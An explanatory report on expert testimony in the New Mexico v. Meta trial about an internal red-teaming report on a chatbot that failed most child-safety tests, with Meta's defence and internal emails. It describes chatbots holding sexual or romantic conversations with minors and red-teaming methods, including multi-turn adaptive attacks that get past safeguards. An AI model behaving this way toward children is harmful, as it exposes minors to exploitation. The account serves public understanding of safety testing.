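# Meta's Unreleased Chatbot and Its Failed Child-Safety Tests: The February 2026 Testimony in New Mexico v. Meta

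## What the jury heard on 16 February 2026

*State of New Mexico v. Meta Platforms* is a lawsuit over children's safety on social media. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed it on 5 December 2023 against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. He accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers children face on its platforms and of creating a public nuisance, which in law is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. A jury in Santa Fe heard the first phase of the case in February and March 2026.

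The suit was about social media, but on 16 February Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, told the jurors about an internal Meta document in which a chatbot product had failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation. Meta says it never released the product.

### The suit and the jury's question

The case grew out of an undercover investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that state investigators opened social media accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response. The decoys posed as children 14 and younger. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*, they received sexually explicit images and posts even when they had shown no interest in such material. Meta argued that it had told its users about the risks and the limits of its enforcement. "Meta disclosed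 this, it did not deceive anyone," its side told the jury at the opening of the trial.

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields internet platforms from liability for what other people post on them, so a suit that blamed Meta for its users' posts would probably have failed. Torrez therefore sued over the company's own conduct. According to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing on the case, the main allegations are that Meta made deceptive claims about safety, ran recommendation systems that steered minors toward harm, had no effective age checks and designed its products to be addictive.

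Judge Bryan Biedscheid divided the trial in two, as he explains in the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury would decide only the claims under the Unfair Practices Act, the state's consumer protection law. Biedscheid would decide the nuisance claim himself in May, and he kept most of the evidence about statewide harm from the jurors to avoid confusing them. The jurors had to decide whether Meta's statements and omissions had given an inaccurate picture of its platforms and their risks. In such a trial, an internal safety test matters mostly because it can show that a company knew of a danger, which jurors can then compare with what the company told the public.

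Newsday reported that the New Mexico case was also state prosecutors' first stand-alone trial in the wave of lawsuits against social media companies over harm to children. The jury found against Meta on 24 March.

### How chatbots entered the case

Chatbots do not appear among the main allegations in the state's briefing, partly because Meta AI Studio, which lets users create personalised chatbots, opened to the broader public in July 2024, about seven months after Torrez sued. Meta calls its chatbots with a persona "AI characters", whether the company or a user made them.

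The state's original complaint was about Facebook and Instagram, and the danger it described to children came from other people, typically adults whom Meta's recommendation systems had brought within reach. When a child talks to a chatbot, Meta's own software writes the replies, which made chatbots a natural addition to a suit about the company's conduct.

Meta's chatbots publicly became part of the case in January 2026, a few weeks before the trial, when a court filing disclosed Meta employees' internal emails and messages. The filing alleged that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters the same month. The two sides fought over the use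 of the company's chatbot records, but one of those records was before the jury by mid-February.

### Discovery and red teaming

The state obtained such documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. These can include a company's internal memos, test results and chat messages. The other side's lawyers and expert witnesses can study them, and a jury can see them if the judge allows it. Torrez had built his case on this material. When the trial began, he predicted that "some of the most damning information" would come from inside Meta, News From The States reported, and he expected the company to accuse the state of cherry-picking.

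The document that McCoy discussed on 16 February recorded the results of red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it break its rules. Chatbot testers usually start with a list of harms that the company's content policy forbids. They send messages meant to draw out a forbidden answer and compare each reply with the policy. A reply that breaks the policy is called a violating response, and the failure rate for a category of harm is the share of its tests that the product failed. Developers can respond to failures by retraining the model, adding filters, testing again or holding the product back.

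A later Meta project gives some idea of how such work is done. Hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers and asked chatbots from other companies, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, about suicide, drugs and sex, according to *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026), which reported on a WIRED investigation. Nothing connects that project to the document in the Santa Fe courtroom, but posing as a vulnerable user and recording the chatbot's responses is a common technique in child-safety testing.

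### McCoy's testimony

McCoy co-directs the Center for Cybersecurity at New York University and co-founded a research group there that studies online safety. With Laura Edelson, a co-director of that group, and Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, he had written a study of Instagram's protections for teenagers, which other participants referred to during the trial, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). Béjar also testified in the case. McCoy was not a neutral party, since the state had hired him and he had already criticised the company in print. His opinions about the chatbot results should be read with that in mind, but the percentages came from Meta's own document.

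On 12 February Biedscheid admitted McCoy as an expert in "social media integrity systems", "integrity" being the industry's word for keeping abuse and harmful content off a platform. The next day McCoy took the jury through internal papers on features such as autoplay and endless scroll. He said the papers "demonstrate Meta was aware of some of the harmful outcomes", according to *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026), a report for the regulatory news service MLex.

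McCoy turned to product testing on Monday 16 February. His general claim was that Meta had released chatbot features and Reels, its short-video format, without testing them properly. Hughes (2026), in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*, reported that McCoy based this claim on internal company documents. He had access to them as an expert witness because Meta had turned them over to Torrez in discovery.

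One was the June 2025 report, an internal red-teaming document that bears the date 6 June 2025. It covered three categories of harm, and the news site Axios, in *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, published the failure rate for each:

| Category in the June 2025 report | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
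| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

The tested product failed about two-thirds of the tests in the first category and more than half in the last. Axios reported the percentages but not the number of tests.

McCoy then told the jury that, given how severe some of the types of conversation were, this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to". He was judging severity, which a failure rate does not measure because it counts mild and grave breaches of policy alike. He could make that judgment because he had read the underlying document, while newspaper readers had to rely on his account.

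McCoy also said that red teaming of this kind "should definitely" take place before a company offers a product to the public, especially when minors may use it. It is unclear whether Meta's tests met that standard. The Axios article mentions Meta AI Studio as background but does not identify it as the tested product, and the June 2025 report came about eleven months after the Studio had opened to the broader public. The tests came too late if they examined the Studio as people were already using it, but in time if they examined a new product or version that Meta was still deciding whether to launch.

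Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied on X that the company's red teaming had revealed concerns, so it had not launched the product. He wrote that Meta tests its products to find such problems.

That is hard to reconcile with McCoy's description of the results as coming from the product "when it was deployed". The public record does not identify the product clearly enough to resolve the discrepancy.

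### One news report, and its revision

Almost everything the public knows about the three failure rates comes from Axios, which relied on video of the trial from Courtroom View Network, a company that films civil trials. The video existed only because Biedscheid had denied Meta's requests to prohibit filming. *Bellwether META Social Media Safety Trial Begins In New Mexico* (Siegel, 2026), a post on the network's blog, explains that New Mexico's rules presume that cameras may film public proceedings, and that dozens of reporters around the country were following the trial remotely. In Los Angeles, where another trial over social media and teenagers opened the same week, the judge refused every request for a camera.

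The network filmed only what happened in front of the jury, so its recordings leave out any argument between the lawyers and the judge over whether to admit a document. New Mexico News, which also streamed the trial, warned viewers that a black screen might mean the court had barred a witness or a piece of evidence from the broadcast. A reporter watching remotely could hear the testimony and copy down figures, but would not have had the June 2025 report to study.

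Axios changed its article the same day. The first version, headlined "Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots, per its own tests", opened by stating that Meta's chatbots fail to protect minors from sexual exploitation "nearly 70% of the time", and noted that the company had not immediately responded to a request for comment. After Stone replied, the headline became *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

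The failure rates stayed the same, but the change of subject changes what they describe. Readers of the first headline would have taken the figures to describe chatbots that teenagers were using at the time. The second limits them to one product that, according to Meta, no teenager ever used. It also states as fact that the product was "unreleased", which was Meta's position and which McCoy's testimony appeared to contradict. Neither headline is a finding about what the tested product was.

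But McCoy's own faculty, NYU Tandon, still has a notice of his testimony under the original headline, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. It says that Meta's chatbots violated content policies "up to 67% of the time" and does not mention that Meta denies having launched the product. MLex's coverage gives some independent support to the Axios account, since Hughes also reported that McCoy had criticised Meta's testing of its chatbots that Monday, but there is no comparable second source for the percentages.

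Checking them would require the exhibit or the transcript, and neither appears to be openly available as of early December 2026. A transcript certainly exists, because Biedscheid cites the trial record by page in his judgment of 6 August 2026 for the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico. His citations run from page 2,877 on 13 February to page 3,550 on 17 February, so McCoy's testimony about the chatbot should lie somewhere in between. The judge quotes none of that testimony. He cites McCoy only for what he said on 12 and 13 February, and he does not cite the June 2025 report. On sexualised interactions with Meta's chatbots, he relies on a different expert, Brian Levine, who testified in May, when the jury was no longer sitting.

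The remaining source is video from Courtroom View Network, which lists a 16 February session in its archive and says it recorded the full proceeding. Someone with access could at least compare McCoy's words with the two versions of the Axios article.

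## The state's view: Meta knew its chatbots were unsafe for minors

New Mexico's lawyers saw the June 2025 report as part of a pattern that went back years. In January 2024, a few weeks after he had sued, Torrez said that Meta employees had for years "tried to sound the alarm" about executives' decisions that exposed children to sexual exploitation, as Fortune (2024) reported. In her closing argument in March 2026, his lawyer Linda Singer told the jury that for a decade Meta had failed "over and over again to act honestly and transparently", according to Fortune. On this view, the company's leaders already had a habit of overruling their child-safety staff, and they did it again when they built chatbots.

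### The argument in steps

To prove deception, the state had to connect what Meta knew with what it told the public. The New Mexico Department of Justice makes that connection in its briefing: Meta assured the public that children were safe on its platforms, although its own staff and outside experts had repeatedly warned it that they were not. Applied to chatbots, the argument runs like this:

1. Meta's leaders knew that the company's chatbots could have sexual or otherwise harmful conversations with minors.
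2. Meta told the public that the chatbots were suitable for teenagers, or left out the danger.
3. Meta let minors use those chatbots.

If all three statements are true of the same chatbots at the same time, Meta misled parents and teenagers about a product it was offering them.

The June 2025 report supports the first step of the state's argument. The tested product failed more than half of its tests in each of three categories of harm, and Meta had the results in writing by 6 June 2025. But the report doesn't show what Meta told parents, and Meta says it never launched the product. The report also came more than a year after Meta released its first AI companions, so it can't show what Meta knew when it decided to release them. The state needed other documents to establish these points.

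The state got access to Meta's chatbot records late. In a filing of 10 October 2025, Meta argued that chatbots were irrelevant to the case and that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" with two months of fact discovery left, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November, less than three months before the trial began. Only a few chatbot messages have become public, and most date from the first three months of 2024.

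### What the safety staff warned about

The messages come from a state filing made public on 26 January 2026. In it, the state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its integrity staff's recommendations and "declined to impose reasonable guardrails" against sexually exploitative conversations between children and its chatbots. Reuters described the supporting messages in a story that DZRH News republished.

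In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic chatbots with the persona of a minor. He did not think it "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, replied that safety staff should push to block adults from creating such chatbots because "it sexualizes minors".

Sinha and Davis held senior safety roles at Meta, which makes their warnings hard to dismiss. But they were writing about adults who use a chatbot to act out a romance with an imaginary child. The passages Reuters quoted do not address the different danger to a real teenager in a romantic conversation with a chatbot. They are good evidence that senior safety staff objected to Meta's plans for romantic chatbots, but weaker evidence of what Meta knew about the risk to its teenage users.

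An email from Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, is more relevant to the state's claim. Clegg worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of Meta's AI companions. He asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for" and predicted a public backlash. He was guessing how teenagers would behave, and the passage Reuters quoted is about Meta's reputation. Still, he was one of the company's most senior executives, so the state could argue that Meta's top leadership was aware of the concern.

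### Zuckerberg's part

The most serious allegation in the filing is that Zuckerberg drove these decisions, and the evidence for it is second-hand. The filing cites no message or memo that he wrote. It relies on other people's reports of his views, and those reports are inconsistent.

In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted passed on Zuckerberg's opinion that AI companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers. According to the message, Zuckerberg also thought adults should not be able to use chatbots with underage personas for romance, a point on which he agreed with Sinha and Davis.

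Stone, Meta's spokesman, relied on this message when he answered the filing. He said that even the material the state selected showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users. That is a fair reading, but a ban that covers "at least" the younger teenagers may leave out the older ones, and a ban on explicit conversations leaves room for romantic ones that don't describe sex.

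The second document is a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed". He also wanted to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex".

The state can use this as evidence that he pushed against limits in general. It is weak evidence about minors because it mentions only adults. How much it shows depends largely on what staff had proposed before he asked for something less restrictive, which the published extracts don't include.

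The wording is the note-taker's, but it resembles things Zuckerberg has said himself. In a deposition that the jury watched in March 2026, he said he cared "a lot about not cracking down on" the ways people express themselves, and complained of pressure to censor Meta's services, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newswav. He was talking about cosmetic filters on Instagram, which he had allowed back after a temporary ban because he did not find the examples of harm convincing.

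The exchange that helps the state most is from March 2024 and concerns parental controls. One employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", and that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". The two employees also discussed work on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use. The exchange is plainly about minors, and it describes a specific safeguard that staff requested and did not get. However, its account of Zuckerberg's decision is indirect, because the employee was repeating what the AI group's leaders had told staff.

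Meta's reply did not address the decision itself. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a company representative said that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. The staff, however, had wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. The representative added that Meta had announced further controls in October 2025 and had paused teenagers' access to AI characters until the new version was ready. That announcement came about nineteen months after the March 2024 exchange.

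The Wall Street Journal's earlier *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) goes further than the filing. It relied largely on people who had worked on the chatbots or knew of the decisions. They traced the loosening of the rules to a 2023 contest at Defcon, a hacker conference, where participants tried to make chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals', but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for playing it too safe. Meta later made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Staff warned that this would give underage users access to sexual role-play, a warning about minors that is missing from the messages from Sinha and Davis. If this account is right, Meta had a more cautious chatbot and chose to loosen its rules.

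The same article complicates the state's claim that Meta's leaders ignored the warnings. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companion chatbots to older teenagers. In late 2024, after more senior executives joined the lobbying, he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from chatbots made by other users. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had ever resisted adding safeguards.

Meta responded to the filing as a whole by saying that Torrez was "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". It has also said that the wider litigation depends on "cherry-picked quotes and snippets of conversations taken out of context", according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*.

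The charge has some merit. The state chose the extracts, and the February message shows how much a single sentence can alter our view of Zuckerberg's role. But Meta has the complete threads and is best placed to supply the missing context. On parental controls, where context might have helped it most, Meta discussed later improvements instead of providing that context.

### The rules for chatbots

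In August 2025, five months before the filing, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News was among the outlets that carried the story, by Jeff Horwitz, under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots were to use the document, which was more than 200 pages long, to decide which replies were acceptable. It covered the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

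These standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive. They barred it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The standards support the state's argument better than the emails do, because they were working rules for chatbots the public was already using, while an email records what one person thought or heard. According to the standards document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist. It is unclear whether the jury saw it.

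Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Stone said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that Meta had removed them, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently. A representative instead told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals and had never been policy.

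The passages are hard to explain as a drafting mistake, though one is possible. People who approve a 200-page document may not read every example, and the standards cautioned that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But the passages allowed romantic conversation with a child and ruled out descriptions of sexual acts, which suggests that whoever wrote them had thought about where to draw the line. That line roughly matches the one in the February 2024 message about Zuckerberg's views, where the objection was to explicit conversations. The match may be a coincidence, and there is no public evidence that he read or approved the standards.

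Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts pointed out that Meta had left the passages in place until Reuters asked about them. In a letter to Zuckerberg on 8 September 2025, Markey (2025) asked how examples got into the document, who approved them, and whether Meta used the standards in red teaming.

That last question matters for the June 2025 report because the passages were still in the standards when Meta ran the tests. If the testers followed the standards, a romantic reply to a child could have counted as a pass, and the failures would be replies that broke these permissive rules. If they followed the stricter policies Stone described, the same reply would have counted as a failure. The published percentages are compatible with either possibility.

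Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a company producing troubling material itself is different from a company letting a user post it. She thought the moral difference was clear but the legal question was still open. The distinction helped New Mexico because the state had built its case on Meta's own conduct.

### What Meta told parents

The second step of the argument, about public assurances, has the least supporting evidence when applied to chatbots. The best-documented example is Meta's Parents Guide to Generative AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the guide described Meta's AI tools as "available to everyone" and mentioned guidelines on what a model "can and cannot produce". The guide did not mention companionship or romantic role-play.

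The Journal took this to mean that Meta had told parents the chatbots were safe for all ages. The quoted words are weaker, since a product can be available to all ages without being safe for them. The state has a better argument from what the guide omitted, and the Unfair Practices Act covers omissions as well as false statements. A parent who read that guidelines controlled the chatbots would assume that the guidelines ruled out romantic conversations with children, but Meta's internal standards allowed them. If the standards already allowed them when the guide was available to parents, the guide was misleading even if every sentence in it was true.

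Stone's August 2025 statement raises a similar difficulty. He told the public that Meta had "clear policies" against sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but conceded that a document its staff worked from had permitted romantic role-play with children. Because the statement came with this admission and a correction, it is a poor example of concealment.

Biedscheid later agreed with the state that Meta had not told its users enough about the risks. In his judgment for the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, he found that Meta's published enforcement reports were hard to reach from its apps and did not make up for its misrepresentations. Those reports cover rule-breaking material on Meta's social media platforms, and his findings on disclosure do not mention chatbots.

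### From the tested product to the released chatbots

By 6 June 2025, the date on the June 2025 report, people outside Meta had also warned it about the danger. In September 2023 Markey first asked Zuckerberg to keep minors away from the company's chatbots, accusing it of "rushing out a product prematurely". He also asked whether Meta had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users, and he says the company ignored the question. After the Journal published its investigation in April 2025, a group of senators wrote to Zuckerberg about "repeated warnings and apparent internal concerns", in a letter published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025). On 27 May, Alaska announced that it had joined a coalition of 28 state attorneys general demanding answers about Meta AI and minors, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Taylor Joins Coalition Urging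 Meta to Address AI Sex Exploitation* (2025).

The 2025 letters followed press reports, so they add little independent evidence of how the chatbots behaved. But they make it hard for Meta to say it did not know of the problem that summer.

*Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things sexual* (Nusca, 2025) noted that Meta objected to the Journal's method but did not deny its findings. A spokesman called the way the reporters had used the chatbots "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Clegg's email weakens that defence, because he had expected teenagers to use the chatbots for sexual conversations without any prompting from reporters. Biedscheid was also unpersuaded, writing that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools and had then "expressed exasperated surprise" when people misused its chatbots.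 He concluded that harmful use was "reasonably expected". This finding concerns what Meta should have foreseen and falls short of the state's claim that Meta knew its chatbots were unsafe.

The Journal also quoted a Meta employee's internal note about earlier red teaming, according to which testers had found multiple cases where the AI broke its rules within a few messages, even after the user gave an age of 13. The quote appeared in a passage about Meta AI, which was available to everyone aged 13 and over. The note may therefore be better evidence than the June 2025 report of what Meta knew about a chatbot that minors could use, although it gives no failure rate and the Journal did not date it.

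The June 2025 report gives precise figures, but the public cannot tell which product they describe. To apply those figures to the chatbots that teenagers were using, the state has to assume that the tested product and the released ones behaved alike.

The assumption has some basis. The Journal reported that Meta AI and the user-made chatbots ran on the same technology, and a new product from the same company might well have shared it. But a chatbot's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its filters and the type of account using it. In the spring of 2025, after the Journal had presented its findings, Meta made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, with tighter limits on romantic role-play. The two versions could then answer the same message differently, so a failure rate measured on the adult version would have been wrong for the teenage one. Two separate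 products could differ even more, and developers may also change a product between a test and its release.

Even if Meta never launched the tested product, results this bad gave the company a strong reason to run the same tests on every chatbot that minors could already use. They do not establish that Meta released another product in the same condition. Teenagers kept access to at least some of Meta's AI characters for another seven months. If Meta ran the same tests on those chatbots, the failure rate could go a long way towards proving or rebutting the state's case, but no such results are public.

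Without the June 2025 report, the state could still base its argument about chatbots on the emails and the content standards, which concern chatbots that Meta did release. The argument would be narrower, however, because those documents are mostly about romantic conversations that Meta had decided to permit. The report is about replies that Meta's rules forbade and its safeguards failed to stop.

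## Meta's view: the tests worked and the product was not launched

Meta argues that the June 2025 report shows its safety process working. In response to McCoy, it says that testers design red teaming to draw out violating responses, that the results do not show how people experience the product, and that the findings led it not to launch the product. Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others. For example, Meta's decision not to launch does not establish that the 66.8% figure came from a very hard test.

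The answer fits the company's wider defence. In January 2026 a spokesperson said that Meta carries out "in-depth research" on young people's safety and uses it to make changes, according to KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation*. Its lawyers argued that Meta had disclosed the limits of its safeguards on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2023) had made a similar disclosure about its chatbots in a letter to Senator Markey, writing that no AI model is perfect and that it warned users about "inaccurate or inappropriate outputs". A company that expects its products to fail sometimes, and looks for the failures, will have documents like the June 2025 report.

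### Why a searching test finds failures

Companies pay red teamers to find faults, so if they find none, they may just not have tried hard enough. A chatbot can refuse every blunt request and still comply in a longer conversation. A persistent team will then report a much higher failure rate than a team that tries only blunt requests, which will report a rate near zero for the same chatbot.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the language model on which it built its first chatbots, shows how this works in practice. Employees, contractors and outside vendors attacked successive versions over several months, and Meta counted how many prompts each tester wrote per hour that triggered a violating response. For one version of the model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45, which means the time a tester needed to find a violating response rose from about half an hour to more than two hours.

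The researchers also kept the prompts that had drawn unsafe responses and tried them on the next version, which on average handled 90% of them safely. The old version's failure rate on these prompts was therefore 100%, and the new version's was about 10%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot misbehaves in ordinary use. If the June 2025 testers relied heavily on prompts that an earlier version had already failed, a failure rate of 66.8% would be unsurprising.

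For its next generation of models, Meta built larger standing tests, with more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The hostile prompts ranged from direct requests to sophisticated attempts to get around the safeguards. Meta also included borderline but harmless questions to detect excessive refusals, because a chatbot could comply with the content policy by refusing everything. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes, describes an automated attacker that Meta introduced with Llama 4, its 2025 generation, to imitate a moderately skilled user over several messages. Llama 4 is the generation closest in time to the June 2025 report, although nothing public shows which model the tested product used.

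The best support for Meta's argument comes from a later model, Muse Spark, which Meta began using in its assistant in April 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the deployed system refused at least 98% of requests in four sets of tests on biological, chemical and cyber misuse and social engineering. But on a much harder test, in which another AI adapted its attack over several messages, the model broke the content policy 44.6% of the time. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 31.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.7%.

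The refusal tests covered narrower subjects and ran on the complete product, so the attacker's skill does not explain the whole gap. Still, leading models failed a hard test between about a third and four-fifths of the time. The 66.8% failure rate falls within that range, so it does not by itself show that the tested product was unusually bad.

Meta's view is harder to defend because nobody outside the case can tell whether the June 2025 tests were hard. The company has not published the prompts or said how long the conversations were or how skilled the testers were. The Wall Street Journal quoted an internal note about earlier red teaming in which chatbots broke the rules within a few messages, which suggests that Meta's testers did not always have to work hard. If the June 2025 testers mostly wrote what an ordinary 14-year-old might write, a failure rate of two-thirds would be alarming.

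A comparison with other companies' chatbots would help, and Meta may have the data for one. It sent more than 45,000 prompts to rivals' chatbots in a single round of tests in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI*. Meta defended this as responsible, industry-standard testing. If it put the same prompts to its own products, it could say whether they did better or worse, but no such comparison is public.

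### Test results and ordinary use

Meta has two good reasons to say that the results do not show how people experience the product. The obvious one is that most users never send the messages that red teamers send, so even a chatbot that fails most hostile tests may produce few violating responses in a million ordinary conversations.

The other reason is that testers may examine a product before it has all its safeguards. In its 2023 letter, Meta told Markey that it had built algorithms to scan replies and filter out harmful ones before users saw them. A tester reading the model's raw output would count a harmful reply as a failure even if the filter would have blocked it. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy for managing the most severe risks from its models, Meta typically starts by testing a version without safety measures to establish how dangerous the model is by itself.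 It then adds safeguards and checks whether they are adequate.

That policy dates from April 2026 and covers catastrophic risks, so it is only a guide to what the June 2025 testers might have done. McCoy's statement that the results came from the product "when it was deployed" suggests otherwise.

Even if the tests are a poor guide to ordinary use, as Meta argues, the company still has to show what ordinary use was like, and only Meta could do so at scale. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes automated systems that monitor live traffic for unexpected problems, because no test before release is exhaustive. Since 2026 Meta has also used other systems to sort teenagers' conversations by topic and flag those about self-harm. With these tools, Meta should be able to estimate how often a teenager receives a violating response, but it has not published an estimate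 that parents could compare with the test results.

Outside testers have supplied some of the missing evidence. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, tested the released Meta AI and judged it unsafe for anyone under 18. Its full assessment, *Meta AI*, found that the chatbot did not consistently help users in crisis and engaged with sexual content, yet refused legitimate questions about friendship and growing up. Meta could object that these tests don't measure typical use either, but they examined a chatbot that a 13-year-old could open in Instagram. Nobody has established that this was true of the chatbot in the failed child-safety tests. Some teenagers also push a chatbot much as a tester would, and Biedscheid later held that Meta should have expected harmful use.

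### From a bad result to a launch decision

Meta's most important claim is that it did not launch the product. If that is true, no teenager was exposed to the tested product through a public release. The claim also matches the approach Meta described in its 2023 letter, where it wrote that it used red teaming to improve its chatbots, built safeguards before launch, and was releasing features in stages so that it could address concerns before giving more people access.

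The 2026 framework explains in more detail how a bad result is supposed to affect a launch:

1. Staff anticipate what a new model will be able to do, how Meta plans to release it and what could go wrong.
2. They test it, add safeguards and test whether the safeguards work.
3. They assess the risk that remains. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk then orders more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the release.

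Meta also describes a "mandatory risk review process for new launches across the company", in which a product team must show that it has reduced the risks enough and that the safeguards are in place. That review is more relevant to a chatbot for teenagers than the framework's own thresholds, which cover only chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. In the first version of the policy, Meta defined its high and moderate thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out such a threat. Meta takes the same approach to its recent releases. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) justifies releasing the model on the ground that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

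Meta appears to have published no equivalent for child safety, such as a failure rate above which it would refuse to launch a chatbot that minors can use. In April 2026 Meta wrote that it tests models against its child-safety policies and works to drive the success rate of attacks "as low as possible". That goal does not specify when a product team should stop a launch. Without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell whether a result of 66.8% would have blocked the product automatically or left the decision to an executive.

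Meta's release of Muse Spark complicates its account. Meta released the model even though it had failed 44.6% of the time under adaptive attack, a weakness the company publicly acknowledged. An outside team of human testers also found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta reported that it had fixed most of them in its assistant before launch. A high failure rate in red teaming does not always stop a launch at Meta, and sometimes it shouldn't, since the final product may have safeguards that the tested model lacked. Meta could reasonably have treated the June 2025 results more strictly because child sexual exploitation is much graver than the subjects of a general content policy test, but the percentages alone cannot confirm that it did.

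No launch record for the tested product is public. Meta has not said who decided to hold it back, when, or what happened to it afterwards. "Did not launch" could mean that Meta abandoned the product, or that it fixed the faults and later released something similar under another name. *Meta Shares Truth About Troubled AI Chatbot*, a news item on Stone's reply, described Meta as having "halted the release", which would mean that it had planned one. If so, the company probably has a document recording the change of plan and the reason.

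Under its framework, Meta publishes a safety report when it releases a model, so the lack of a public record for a cancelled product is not suspicious in itself. But it means that the public has only a spokesman's word for the central fact in Meta's defence. Critics also doubt the launch review itself. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the Washington privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises Meta for shifting its risk assessments from human reviewers to AI.

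Even if Stone's account is fully accurate, Meta's decision not to launch one product does not show anything about the chatbots it was already offering. Stone's reply therefore does not answer McCoy's broader criticism of Meta's testing, which Hughes reported.

### What Meta changed for teenagers

Meta did later change its released chatbots. On 29 August 2025, twelve weeks after the date on the June 2025 report, Stone announced that Meta was training its AI systems to avoid flirtatious conversations with minors and discussions of self-harm or suicide with them. Meta was also temporarily limiting minors' access to certain AI characters. Singh (2025), in *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*, placed the announcement after that month's revelations about Meta's chatbot standards and after Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. Internal tests may have contributed, but the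 public pressure is enough to explain the changes.

In October, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). They promised that parents would be able to turn off private chats with AI characters, block individual characters and see the topics their teenagers discussed. Meta AI would remain available even if a parent turned the characters off. The controls were due to begin on Instagram early in 2026. Mosseri and Wang wrote that teenagers could already use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and that Meta had begun to model its chatbots' replies to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and over.

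Meta then went further than it had promised. On 23 January 2026 it added a note to the October announcement saying it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's birthday and anyone Meta's age-prediction technology flagged as a likely teenager. Three days after the note, the filing with the employees' messages about chatbots became public, and the trial opened on 9 February.

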